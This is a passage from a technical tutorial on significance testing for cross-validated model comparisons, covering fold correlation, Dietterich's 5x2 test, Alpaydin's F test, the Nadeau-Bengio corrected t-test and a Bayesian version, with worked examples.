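where σ²_HO is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. More splits shrink the first term towards zero while the second approaches τ, which reflects the luck of having drawn this particular data set. New folds rearrange the same examples, so they provide no second draw of that luck.

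With 30 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, a t-test on all the fold differences treats them as 300 independent measurements and divides s² by 300. But the repeats reuse the same data, so adding more of them cannot reduce the true variance of the mean difference below a certain level. Even if A and B are equally good in general, one will usually be slightly better on this data set, and enough repeats will make that small accidental lead significant.

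Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on pairs of models that were equally good by design. They made two copies of a sample, randomly shuffled the same proportion of labels in each, and ran the same learning method on both with the same folds. Their 420 scenarios used data on handwritten digits, brain imaging, forest types and metabolic pathways, with different sample sizes, amounts of label noise and ways of choosing the settings. At the 5% level, the paired t-test's average false-positive rate was about 19% for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% for 30 repeats, and it kept rising towards 100% with more repeats.

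These figures fit the simple formula quite well. A single correlation of about 0.13 would produce a 19% rate with ten differences. With 300 differences, even an average correlation of 0.1 would produce about 74%. The true correlations surely differ between scenarios, and none of the scenarios involved a fine-tuned language model, so 0.13 can't be assumed to hold in other studies. But it suggests that the 15% in the calculation above is a realistic order of magnitude.

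Eve and colleagues found the same gap between estimating and testing on real data, including with fine-tuned language models. When a very large test set showed a clear difference between two procedures, more splits made the better one more likely to come out ahead in cross-validation. A significance test within a single cross-validation run detected those differences far less often, and more splits did not change that.

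### How large the covariance can get

Nobody can estimate γ without bias from one data set, but one can measure it by simulating many data sets and seeing how the errors vary together. Bengio and Grandvalet did this for ordinary least-squares regression with 30 input variables and ten-fold cross-validation. They varied the size of the training set from 60 to 600 examples and split the variance of the cross-validation score into the parts due to σ², ω and γ.

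With well-behaved data, γ contributed a large part of the variance when the training sets were small. As the training sets grew, the total variance dropped sharply, and what remained came mainly from σ². By then, the fitted models were nearly the same whichever fold was left out.

In the other version, about 5% of the examples were outliers, whose inputs and noise had 100 times the usual variance. γ then contributed about as much as σ², even with 600 training examples, or 20 for each input variable. The second link between folds could explain this, because an outlier worsens the score of its own test fold and also distorts the models tested on the other nine.

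In an experiment with a fixed sample of 120 examples, the three contributions changed smoothly as k increased from 2 to 120, but no value of k eliminated the problem. More folds mean more overlap between training sets but also smaller changes from one training set to the next, so it is hard to say in general which k gives the smallest γ.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, derive an exact formula for the majority procedure's between-fold covariance when the labels are coin flips. On large data sets, the covariance is smallest with three folds and grows roughly in proportion to √k/n, where k is the number of folds and n the number of examples. For 2,000 examples and ten folds, the formula gives a correlation between fold errors of about 0.15, which makes the true variance of the mean error about 2.8 times the t-test's average estimate. The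 case is artificial because real fine-tuning labels are not random, but it shows that using a large data set or a very simple procedure does not guarantee independent folds.

### When the uncorrected test is harmless

The t-test's variance estimate is right on average if γ is zero. If γ is negative, the estimate is too large and the test is conservative. At ten folds, a correlation of −0.05 would cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 1%. The negative range is small, though, since the correlation there cannot go below −0.11 but can in principle reach 1. The fold differences alone do not show whether γ is positive or negative.

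The test is also harmless when training is very stable. If the predictions hardly change with which fold is left out, the pairs of trained models all behave like one fixed pair, and both ω and γ are close to zero. For the test to be harmless, γ must be small compared with σ²/n, a stricter condition than being small compared with σ². Equal accuracy among the trained models is not enough, because in the majority example they are always equally accurate, yet the folds are still correlated because the predictions change.

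Some of the scenarios Zeng and colleagues tested may have met this standard. In about 64% of all the scenarios, the whole 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate of a single run lay above 5%. The other 36% are weaker evidence of an acceptable rate than they look, because most scenarios had only about 100 repetitions. With so few, a measured rate had to reach roughly 10% before its whole interval lay above 5%.

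The simplest harmless case is a model that never trains on the folds. Nachum and colleagues' baseline is a constant predictor, a procedure that returns the same function whatever data it receives. If its true error is p, its cross-validation error has variance p(1−p)/n for any number of folds, the same as on a single test set of n examples. The same holds for a language model that answers questions with fixed weights and a fixed prompt.

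In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, for example, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 language models on 14 basic tasks such as sorting, adding and finding a median. For each task they generated three folds of new problems, with 1,000 problems per fold for open models and 100 for closed ones, and reported the mean and standard deviation across folds. The paper describes this as k-fold cross-validation, but no model trained on any fold. Each fold is another test set, so neither link exists and γ is zero.

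A paired t-test on the three fold differences between two of these models would therefore not be affected by the dependence described above. Srivastava and colleagues instead ran their paired t-tests across the 14 tasks, which answers a different question. Using the folds would be valid but inefficient, because with only three differences, a result is significant at the 5% level only if t exceeds 4.30. Comparing the models' answers to all 3,000 problems would lower that threshold to about 1.96.

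The exemption no longer applies once the folds influence the models. If a researcher picks the prompt's worked examples from the other folds, or tunes its wording on them, this serves the same role as training. Each fold then helps shape the system tested on the other folds, so γ may no longer be zero.

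## Dietterich's experiments and the 5×2 test

The number of false positives from the uncorrected fold t-test depends on γ, which varies with the procedures and the data. The best-known measurements come from Dietterich's 1998 paper. He set up comparisons in which neither procedure was better, counted the false positives from each of five tests, and recommended one of them, the 5×2 test, as a replacement for the fold t-test.

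The other four tests were already in use:

- *McNemar's test* trains both procedures once on two thirds of the data and tests them on the rest. It uses only the examples that exactly one of the two models gets right.
- *The difference-of-proportions test* uses the same split but treats the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets.
- *The resampled t-test* draws 30 random splits of this kind and runs a paired t-test on the 30 differences. Dietterich described it as the most popular test in machine learning at the time.
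- *The ten-fold t-test* is the uncorrected fold t-test with k = 10.

### A simulation without any training

In his first experiment, Dietterich simulated the errors of A and B without training any models. Each example in an imaginary population had one fixed probability that A would get it wrong and another that B would. In the main version, A had a 5% chance of error on one half of the population and 15% on the other, and B had the reverse. Both therefore had an overall error rate of 10%, but any sample with too many examples from one half would make one of them look better. He intended this as a worst case. In each of 1,000 trials, he drew 300 examples and applied all five tests at the 5% level.

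The difference-of-proportions test and the resampled t-test exceeded 5%. The resampled t-test was much the worst, and more splits made it worse still. A rough calculation from the design shows why:

1. The surplus of one kind of example in a sample of 300 has a standard deviation of √300, or about 17 examples. This gives A or B an accidental lead with a standard deviation of about 0.58 points.
2. All the splits come from the same 300 examples, so averaging over more splits does not remove this lead.
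3. The t-test's standard error reflects only the variation between splits. It is about 0.78 points with 30 splits and 0.43 with 100.
4. The true standard deviation of the average combines both parts. It is about 0.97 points with 30 splits and 0.72 with 100, which implies false-positive rates of about 11% and 24%.

The simulation drew a new random error each time an example came up, but real models tend to repeat their mistakes on the same example, so they would probably do worse.

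The ten-fold t-test passed, but it could hardly have failed in this simulation. Each example was tested once, and errors on different examples were independent, so γ was zero. Dietterich shifted the error probabilities slightly from fold to fold to imitate good and bad training sets, but he applied the same shift to A and B, so it mostly cancels in the difference. He acknowledged that the simulation leaves out the effect of overlapping training sets.

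### Two matched classifiers on three tasks

The second experiment used two real learning methods that were fast enough to train many thousands of times. C4.5 builds decision trees, and nearest neighbour gives a new example the label of the most similar training example. The three tasks were an artificial problem called EXP6, recognising printed letters, and predicting diabetes among Pima women.

On each of these tasks one method was more accurate than the other, so Dietterich deliberately made the better one less accurate. On EXP6 and the letter data he gave nearest neighbour a badly weighted distance measure, and on the diabetes data he added random errors to C4.5's predictions. He adjusted these changes until the two methods' average error rates matched on separate calibration examples.

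The tests Dietterich compared train on different amounts of data. From a data set of 300 examples, the ten-fold t-test trains on 270, McNemar's test on 200 and the 5×2 test on 150. He therefore matched the two algorithms' average accuracy separately at each of the three sizes, so that the null hypothesis was true for every test. It was also the right null hypothesis for a claim about training procedures, because he matched average accuracy over many training sets and let individual pairs of trained models differ.

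Dietterich dropped the resampled t-test because it was too unreliable and required too much computation. Of the four remaining tests, only the ten-fold t-test exceeded its target false-positive rate across 1,000 data sets per task. Its rate reached roughly 10%, about twice the target. By the formula for correlated folds, a correlation of only about 0.05 between fold differences would produce that rate. Dietterich also measured the correlation directly on the letter data. It was significantly above zero for two folds of the same cross-validation, but indistinguishable from zero for two folds from cross-validations of separate data sets.

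He illustrated the dependence with a nearest-neighbour classifier and two folds. Suppose one class forms a small cluster. If the whole cluster lands in one fold, the model trained on the other fold has no examples of that class and misclassifies the entire cluster. The model trained with the cluster also does worse, because some of the cluster's points become misleading neighbours for examples of the other class. If the cluster is split evenly, both models do well. The two scores therefore rise or fall together, even though the training sets share no examples.

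The Type I error rate of McNemar's test did not exceed 5% in any of the experiments. This is a little surprising, because the test looks at only one pair of trained models, and even two equally good procedures will usually produce models of unequal accuracy. The likely explanation is that with only 100 test examples, sampling noise was much larger than these differences in accuracy. With a test set of 10,000, the error rate may exceed 5%.

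### Power, and when to prefer the fold t-test

To measure power, Dietterich reduced the damage step by step, so that the gap between the two methods grew by known amounts. The ten-fold t-test detected the gaps far more often than the other tests. Of the tests whose false positive rate stayed within the 5% level, the 5×2 test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's.

The tests with acceptable false-positive rates all had low power. On the letter-recognition task, they detected a gap of about ten percentage points only about a third of the time. On the diabetes task, every test missed the largest gap, about 3.5 points, at least four times out of five.

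The ten-fold t-test's lead in power comes partly from its excess false positives and partly from a real advantage, since it averages over all 300 examples. The experiment does not separate the two. Doing so would require raising the test's threshold until its false-positive rate was 5% and then measuring power again.

Dietterich still recommended the ten-fold t-test where missing a real difference is the worse error. This makes sense for a team that is screening ideas that are quick to try and will test the promising ones properly on new data. He also called it the test of choice for anyone who wants to be confident that there is no difference, which is harder to accept. On the diabetes task, a non-significant result was the usual outcome even when the methods differed by several points, so it was poor evidence that they were equal. A confidence interval that allowed for the dependence would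 show directly how large a difference is consistent with the data.

### A badly estimated mean or an underestimated variance

Dietterich traced the large t values to the numerator of the t statistic, which depends on the mean difference across folds. Using synthetic data, he compared ordinary cross-validation, where training sets overlap, with a procedure that used non-overlapping training sets. Overlap made the variance of the fold differences only slightly too low, but the mean was occasionally far off. Bengio and Grandvalet, and most later writers, blame the variance estimate instead.

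Both accounts describe the effect of γ, but they use "variance" for different quantities. Take ten folds, a variance of 1 for each fold difference and a correlation of 0.1:

| Quantity | If folds were independent | With correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sample variance of the fold differences (s²) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| True variance of the mean difference | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| The t-test's average estimate of that variance | 0.10 | 0.09 |

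The first row shows the variance that Dietterich found to be only slightly too low. The second row shows his badly estimated mean, which differs from the true value much more than it would with independent folds. The later account compares the second row with the third and finds that the estimate is less than half what it should be.

The mean difference is an unbiased estimate of the true difference at the reduced training size, so Dietterich's statement that it tends to overestimate the true difference is misleading. When there is no true difference, the mean falls far from zero, in either direction, more often than the t-test allows for.

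The diagnosis suggested replacing the mean in the numerator with the difference from a single fold. When Dietterich did this, the statistic behaved well. The formulas also explain why. At a correlation of 0.1, s² is on average only a tenth below the variance of a single fold difference, while the true variance of the ten-fold mean is 2.11 times its estimate.

### The 5×2 test step by step

The test repeats two-fold cross-validation five times:

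1. Split the data at random into two equal halves.
2. Train A and B on the first half and score both on the second. Record the difference p⁽¹⁾, the score of B minus the score of A. Then swap the halves to get p⁽²⁾.
3. Compute the variance for this halving. With p̄ as the mean of the two differences,

   s² = (p⁽¹⁾ − p̄)² + (p⁽²⁾ − p̄)² = (p⁽¹⁾ − p⁽²⁾)²/2.

4. Repeat with new random halves until there are five pairs of differences and five variances, s₁² to s₅².
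5. Divide the first difference of the first halving by the root of the average variance:

   t = p₁⁽¹⁾ / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5],

   and compare it with the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which puts the two-sided 5% threshold at 2.57.

Each halving adds one degree of freedom because its variance depends only on the difference between two numbers. Two folds suit the test because they give disjoint training sets and large test sets. Large test sets matter because the numerator is a single difference. Dietterich used five halvings because both fewer and more raised the risk of false positives in his exploratory runs. The variance estimate was too noisy with fewer halvings, and the dependence between halvings of the same data probably began to matter with more. He left open whether five is the best number.

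The researcher with 2,000 labelled examples can run this test too. Each half has 1,000 examples, so one example now counts for a tenth of a percentage point. The differences below are again invented and slightly smaller on average than the ten-fold ones.

| Halving | First difference | Second difference | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.620 |
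| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.245 |

The variances average 0.505, and the square root of that is 0.71. The first difference is 1.2 points, so t = 1.2/0.71 = 1.69 and p is about 0.15. The result is not significant, even though B won all ten comparisons. For these data, the first difference would have had to reach 1.83 points to be significant. In the ten-fold test, a mean difference of 0.98 points would have been enough.

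### The assumptions it breaks

The derivation of the t distribution with five degrees of freedom treats each difference as approximately normal, which is reasonable for accuracy on a large half. It also needs three kinds of independence:

- between the two differences in a halving;
- between the five variances;
- between the numerator and the variances.

The first fails because each half is used to train the models tested on the other half. The second fails because all five splits use the same data, although Dietterich's experiments suggested that this failure does the least harm.

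The third fails by construction because p₁⁽¹⁾ appears in both the numerator and s₁². Nadeau and Bengio, who proposed their own corrected t-test in 1999, object that the statistic would therefore not follow a t distribution even in the ideal case. If all ten differences were independent and normal with mean zero, the test would reject about 3% of the time at the nominal 5% level. This agrees with Dietterich's plot of 1,000 values of the statistic on EXP6 with no true difference. The values followed the t distribution fairly well but were less extreme than they should have been in the tails. The flaw makes the test conservative, which is the safer direction of error, but it also reduces the test's already low power.

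The test can still give badly wrong results when scores vary widely from one halving to the next. Dietterich saw this in simulated data but not in his realistic tasks, and advised researchers to check the individual error rates. This can happen in fine-tuning because a run occasionally fails to learn anything. Suppose A fails this way in the first run, so that the first difference is 30 points instead of 1.2. Then t = 3.2 and p is about 0.02, which makes B significantly better because of one failed run. If A fails in any of the nine later comparisons instead, the average variance becomes so large that no difference can be significant.

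### Alpaydin's F test

The worked example has another awkward feature. The order of the ten differences is arbitrary, but only the first goes into the numerator. If the third halving had happened to come first, t would have been 1.9/0.71 = 2.67, with p = 0.04. With that halving's second difference in front, t would have been 0.14. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result can depend on factors of this kind, which should not affect it, and proposed a version that uses all ten differences:

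f = Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)² / (2 Σᵢ sᵢ²).

If the ten differences were independent with mean zero and variance σ², the sum of their squares divided by σ² would follow a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and the sum of the five variances divided by σ² would follow a chi-squared distribution with five. The statistic f is the ratio of the first quantity to the second, each divided by its degrees of freedom. The researcher compares f with the F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 4.74.

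In the worked example, the squared differences add up to 10.21 and the variances to 2.525, so f = 10.21/(2 × 2.525) = 2.02 and p is a little over 0.2, whichever halving comes first. A single failed run cannot produce a significant result either, because f is close to 1 wherever the 30-point difference falls.

Alpaydin's simulations gave this test both a lower false-positive rate and higher power than the original. The extra power presumably comes from using all ten differences. The low false-positive rate has a simple algebraic reason. In each halving the two squared differences add up to s² + 2p̄², so

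f = 1/2 + Σ p̄ᵢ² / Σ sᵢ².

The numerator contains the denominator, so f can't fall below one half and does not exactly follow the F distribution. If the two differences within each halving are independent and normal, f exceeds 4.74 about 2% of the time when the five halvings are also independent of one another, and about 3% of the time when all five have the same mean difference. The F test is therefore also conservative, but its result does not depend on the order of the runs.

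A more recent version of the 5×2 test, from *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023), replaces the t statistic with McNemar's test. It splits the data in half five times in a balanced way and combines the ten correlated tables of right and wrong answers into one "effective" table for the test. The method had a reasonable false-positive rate and promising power in simulations and on real data sets.

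### What halving costs in fine-tuning

Nadeau and Bengio also object that the 5×2 test compares the procedures after training on half the data. The null hypothesis in every version of the test is that EPE(n/2) is the same for A and B, while the researcher wants to know whether EPE(n) is the same.

Dietterich accepted that training on only half the data was a drawback of the 5×2 test, but his experiments could not show how much it matters. He matched the two methods' performance separately at 150, 200 and 270 training examples, and when he measured power, he kept the gap between them at the same relative position at every size. This design excluded cases where one method overtakes the other as the training set grows.

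Such cases are a concern with small labelled data sets. With the invented learning curves that cross just below 2,000 examples, a 5×2 test with enough power would correctly show that the small model is better at 1,000, and the researcher would probably draw the wrong conclusion about 2,000. The test would leave 350 of the 700 labelled comments in the Bengali depression study for each fine-tuning run, and about 100 examples in a data set the size of ACI-Bench.

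Halving the training data can also make training less reliable if a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn the task at all. Computing time is less of an obstacle, because the 5×2 test requires twenty fine-tuning runs, as many as a ten-fold comparison, and each run takes about 56% as much computing time for the same number of passes through the data.

The 5×2 test trains each model on half of the n available examples, which matters little if the learning curves are nearly flat between n/2 and n. But the test is of limited use to someone with 500 labels who is choosing between a small model and a large one, because it compares the models after training on only 250.

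### Later measurements

Dietterich called his conclusions tentative because they rested on two learning algorithms and three data sets. Neither algorithm was a neural network, and every data set in the main comparison had 300 examples. The diabetes trials were also far from independent, because he drew each set of 300 from the same pool of fewer than 1,000 people.

Later studies mostly agree with Dietterich's results, and some find higher error rates. Zeng and colleagues measured an average of about 19% for a single ten-fold run, nearly twice Dietterich's worst case. Their design may explain part of the difference, because they kept the same shuffled labels in every fold, which should raise the correlation between folds.

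In brain imaging, *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* (2013) tested classifiers on 1,000 simulated data sets of pure noise. T-tests on the dependent scores produced far more than 5% false positives. These tests compared one classifier with chance, so the result supports the general point that dependence between scores inflates false positives, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate for comparing two models.

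Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*. They used brain scans to classify Alzheimer's disease, autism and sex, with 222 to 500 people per class. In every fold, they trained one logistic regression and made two models from it by adding a random vector to its coefficients for one and subtracting the same vector for the other, so neither model had an advantage in general. They ran the uncorrected t-test 100 times for each combination of fold count and number of repetitions.

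On the largest data set, the share of significant results rose by an average of 49 percentage points when the number of repetitions went from 1 to 10, and by an average of 7 points when the number of folds went from 2 to 50. Jafrasteh and colleagues found similar patterns with a small neural network and on synthetic data with 10,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the number of repetitions mattered less.

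These shares can include correct detections as well as false positives, because the random vector stayed the same in every fold of a comparison and one model could really be slightly better for that vector. How often this happened depended on the size of the vector, which the researchers chose. The rise with repetitions is more informative than the level, because ten repetitions use the same people as one, though part of the rise could come from averaging out some of the randomness in how the folds were drawn.

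The same study also compared five ordinary classifiers, which gave ten pairs on each data set. It analyzed each pair 100 times, using four tests on each of 25 combinations of folds and repetitions. The uncorrected t-test was significant in 37% of its comparisons on average. For sex classification, no pair differed significantly in all 100 analyses, but every pair did in at least one, except possibly random forest and logistic regression. A researcher who tried several setups and reported the best could easily have found a significant result.

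None of these experiments measured false-positive rates for fine-tuned language models. It is hard to say whether those rates would be higher or lower, because using a new random seed for each fold would lower the correlation between folds, while mislabelled or unusual examples would raise it.

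## The corrected resampled t-test

The 5×2 test limits false positives but requires training every model on half the data. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio keep the training sets large and increase the standard error instead. Their correction needs no extra training runs, and a reader can apply it to a published result with a calculator. But it relies on a guess about the correlation between score differences, because a single data set is not enough to determine that correlation.

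### Where the extra term comes from

Nadeau and Bengio designed the test for random subsampling. The researcher draws J random train/test splits of the same n examples, with n_train examples for training and n_test for testing. Both procedures train on each split, which gives J score differences. Let v be the variance of one difference and ρ the correlation between any two. As with folds, the true variance of the mean difference is v[1 + (J−1)ρ]/J, while the sample variance s² is on average only v(1 − ρ). Dividing the first by the second gives

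Var(d̄)/E[s²] = 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

Multiplying s² by this ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, if the researcher knows ρ. The ordinary t-test uses 1/J alone.

To choose a value for ρ, Nadeau and Bengio make a simplifying assumption: the loss on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two splits are then correlated only because their test sets share examples. With 2,000 examples and test sets of 200, two random test sets have 20 examples in common on average. That is a tenth of each test set, so ρ is 0.1. In general ρ = n_test/n, which turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n_test/n_train. The corrected statistic is

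t = d̄ / √[(1/J + n_test/n_train) s²],

and the researcher compares it with the t distribution with J−1 degrees of freedom.

The extra term does not shrink as J grows, so adding splits can no longer make an arbitrarily small difference significant. Under the simplifying assumption, the corrected variance falls towards σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the loss difference on a single example. This is also the variance from testing one fixed pair of models once on all n examples. The formula therefore accounts for chance variation in the test examples but has no separate term for chance variation in the training sample, which a claim about training procedures must also account for.

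Nadeau and Bengio also proposed the *conservative Z*, a test that avoids guessing ρ. The researcher splits the data into two random halves and runs the whole comparison separately in each. The halves share no examples, so half the squared difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the variance at that smaller data size. Results from less data should vary more, so the estimate is too large for the full data set, which makes the test conservative. Averaging over five to ten random halvings makes the estimate less noisy. This is practical for decision trees but rarely for language models. With 15 splits and ten halvings, it would add 600 fine-tuning runs to the 30 the comparison already needs.

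### The simulations behind it

To measure false positives, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 data sets of 300 examples each from a collection of 20,000 printed letters. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier and, like Dietterich, distorted the nearest-neighbour distance measure until the two were about equally accurate. They ran all tests at the 10% significance level.

The 5×2 test trains on half the data, so for a fair comparison every other test also had to train on 150 examples. The tests that use many splits had test sets of only 30 examples, and each split left 40% of the data unused. Even so, the corrected test was more powerful than the 5×2 test. Its false-positive rate was close to 10%, as were those of the 5×2 test and the conservative Z. The uncorrected resampled t-test had a false-positive rate far above 10%, and the rate for a t-test on a single split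 was also too high.

In further simulations with the usual 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the corrected test and the conservative Z had false positive rates at or slightly below the nominal level. Their power was about equal, and using more than 15 splits increased it little.

These results are good, but they come from small, simple classifiers. The assumed correlation of 0.1 looks reasonable for ten-fold cross-validation because it lies between the values implied by the results of Dietterich (about 0.05) and Zeng and colleagues (about 0.13).

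### The result on the running example

In the ten-fold comparison with 2,000 examples, J is 10 and n_test/n_train is 200/1,800, or 0.111. The correction raises the variance factor from 0.1 to 0.211 but doesn't change the mean difference of 1.10 points or the standard deviation of 1.37 points.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 0.433 | 0.630 |
| t | 2.54 | 1.75 |
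| p | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | 0.12 to 2.08 | −0.32 to 2.52 |
| Smallest significant mean difference (points) | 0.98 | 1.42 |

B's advantage is no longer significant. The best estimate is still 1.10 points, but the interval ranges from B being slightly worse to B being two and a half points better.

For k equal folds, the correction amounts to multiplying the ordinary t by √[(k−1)/(2k−1)], which is 0.69 for ten folds and 0.67 for five. This makes it possible to correct results for which only the p-value is available: convert the p-value to t, multiply, and convert back. The Arabic study of mental health tweets used five folds, and its four significant results change as follows:

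| Comparison | Reported p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, macro-F1, before and after extra pretraining | 0.0309 | about 0.09 |
| MARBERT, accuracy, before and after extra pretraining | 0.001 | about 0.005 |
| CAMeLBERT, recall, before and after extra pretraining | 0.0028 | about 0.01 |
| Full fine-tuning and LoRA, accuracy | 0.0207 | about 0.07 |

The team chose its base model on macro-F1, but the gain in macro-F1 is one of the two results that lose significance after the correction. Its corrected interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.8 points, which includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance. The choice was still reasonable, since the adapted MARBERT scored highest and its gain in accuracy remains significant. Larger effects also remain significant. The endoscopy study's t of 10.46 would fall to about 7.0, still far above the threshold.

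### Why folds do not fit the derivation

Most researchers apply the correction to k-fold cross-validation, where no two test folds share an example. The derivation assumes that the loss does not depend on the choice of training examples. If that were true, the fold differences would be uncorrelated and the ordinary factor of 1/k would be right. The correlation between folds comes entirely from the training data, whose effect the derivation leaves out, so setting ρ to 1/k for folds is a rule of thumb.

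Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, treat ρ as an allowance for overlapping training sets. They acknowledge that Nadeau and Bengio derived it for randomly drawn, overlapping test sets, but defend its use with folds by saying that it works in practice, citing experiments by Remco Bouckaert. This defence is fair, because a formula can give good results for reasons its inventors didn't have in mind. But it makes the case for using the formula with folds empirical, and experiments on decision trees may not carry over to fine-tuned transformers.

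Under the rule of thumb, the corrected factor for k folds is 1/k + 1/(k−1), or roughly 2/k, so the correction about doubles the variance whether there are five folds or fifty. The true shortfall can vary with the number of folds. For the majority procedure on coin-flip labels, the correlation between folds falls only in proportion to 1/√k, more slowly than the assumed 1/k, so the correction becomes less adequate as k grows.

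How well the corrected test works depends on the true correlation. If the differences from ten folds are normally distributed and equally correlated, tests at the 5% level have these false-positive rates:

| True correlation ρ | Uncorrected test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 35% |

The corrected test is too strict when ρ is well below 0.1, which is likely if training is very stable or every run has a fresh seed. For language models that are never trained on the folds, the correction only reduces the test's power.

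The corrected test reports too many false positives when ρ is well above 0.1, which a few mislabelled or unusual examples can cause. At ρ = 0.13, its false positive rate would be about 7%, which is much lower than the uncorrected test's 19% and probably good enough for most purposes. At ρ = 0.3, the correction would be much too small.

### Repeating the cross-validation

With r repeats of k-fold cross-validation, J is rk, and the variance factor is 1/(rk) + 1/(k−1). For ten repeats of ten folds, this is 0.121, compared with 0.01 in the uncorrected test. With ten folds, the corrected standard error cannot fall below a third of s, however many repeats the researcher runs.

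The correction can have a large effect. The scikit-learn example on comparing models uses ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation to compare two versions of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The correction lowers t from 2.61 to 0.75 and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.005 to 0.23.

Nadeau and Bengio's derivation fits repeated cross-validation better than a single run. In ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, each of the 100 test folds shares no examples with the nine other folds in its own repeat, but it shares about a tenth of its examples with each of the 90 folds in other repeats, just as random test sets would. The overlap between test sets alone therefore produces an average correlation of about 0.09, slightly below the 0.1 used in the formula.

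That leaves no allowance for the dependence that comes through the training data. Corani and Benavoli also see only one source of dependence covered, but they count the training overlap as covered and the test overlap as ignored. They know of no method that represents both. If the training data added another 0.1, the correlation would approach 0.2, and a corrected 5% test on 100 differences would have a false-positive rate of around 18%. The uncorrected test's rate would be about 70%, so the correction would still be well worth using.

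Suppose that, in the running example, ten repeats left the mean difference at 1.10 points and the standard deviation at 1.37. The corrected standard error would drop from 0.630 to 0.477, t would rise to 2.31, and p would fall from 0.11 to about 0.02. B's advantage would become significant although the researcher had only reshuffled the same 2,000 examples.

Repeating cross-validation can lower the p-value from the corrected test, and whether the lower value is justified depends on how stable the training is. If the models barely change between folds, the correction is too strict for a single run and about right for the repeats, so the lower p-value is justified, but if the models change a lot, it is too low. Researchers usually don't know which case applies. They should at least fix the number of repeats before seeing any results, because adding repeats until p drops below 0.05 makes a false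 positive more likely.

A good argument for repeating cross-validation anyway is that two researchers with the same data, models and test can reach opposite conclusions because they shuffled the data differently. Bouckaert and Frank studied this problem, which they called *replicability*, in 2004 by rerunning tests on the same data with new random partitions. The results of the 5×2 test and the t-test on a single ten-fold run often changed between reruns. The corrected test on ten repeats of ten folds was much more consistent, and they recommended it. Consistent results can still be wrong, though, because all the partitions come from the same sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance.

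Bouckaert had earlier tried a different correction, using simulation to find how many degrees of freedom the repeated test should have. For ten repeats of ten folds, it should have about ten instead of 99. Nadeau and Bengio's factor of 0.121 is what the ordinary t-test would use for about eight independent differences. By either method, a hundred fine-tuning runs per procedure carry roughly as much information as eight to eleven independent ones.

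### A Bayesian version

Corani and Benavoli's *Bayesian correlated t-test* estimates the probability that B is better, which the corrected p-value of 0.11 does not measure. The test models the score differences as normally distributed around a true mean μ, with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair.

Corani and Benavoli first asked whether ρ could be estimated from the data, and proved that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such a model, fails. When ρ is restricted to zero or more, its maximum likelihood estimate is exactly zero for any set of differences, even if the true correlation is large. As in Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, the estimate fails because of the shift common to all the differences, so they also set ρ to n_test/n.

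A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which describes which values of μ and of the variance are plausible before anyone sees the data. With a suitably uninformative prior, the posterior for μ is a t distribution with J−1 degrees of freedom, centred on d̄ and scaled by the corrected standard error. These are the same numbers as in Nadeau and Bengio's test, so the probability that B is better equals one minus the one-sided p-value, or about 94% in the running example.

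Researchers can also use this distribution to find the probability that μ is large enough to matter. They first choose a *region of practical equivalence*, the range of differences they consider too small to matter. The scikit-learn example sets it at one percentage point in either direction. With the same region, the running example gives a probability of about 56% that B is better by more than a point, 43% that the two procedures are practically equivalent, and less than 1% that A is better by more than a point. These probabilities are more useful than "not significant" to someone deciding whether to switch models.

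However, these probabilities depend on the guess about ρ. The probability that B is better would be 98% if ρ were 0, and about 90% if it were 0.2. The uninformative prior also makes a gain of 20 points as plausible as a gain of one. Most new recipes improve accuracy by a fraction of a point, so a prior concentrated near zero would be more realistic and would lower the 56%.

These tests are easy to run with existing software. The machine-learning package WEKA includes the corrected test, the R package correctR has versions for random splits, single cross-validation and repeated cross-validation, and the Python library baycomp offers the Bayesian test with a region of practical equivalence. The scikit-learn example contains short functions to copy. In any other package, the researcher can run the corrected test by changing only the standard error in an ordinary t-test.

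### The correction in recent studies

In a study of peptides (short chains of amino acids), the correction made no difference in one experiment and helped to remove significance in another. Lee, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *HELM-BERT*, pretrained a language model on peptides written in the chemical notation HELM and compared it with two models that read SMILES, a notation that spells out molecules atom by atom. One task, evaluated with ten-fold cross-validation, was to predict how easily 7,715 ring-shaped peptides pass through a membrane. After full fine-tuning, HELM-BERT explained 72% of the variance in the measurements, compared with 58% and 54% for the other two models.

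Lee and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the mean fold difference divided by the standard deviation of the fold differences, from which a reader can calculate t. For the closer of the two rivals, d was 3.40, so t is about 10.8 without the correction and 7.4 with it, both far above the usual threshold for significance.

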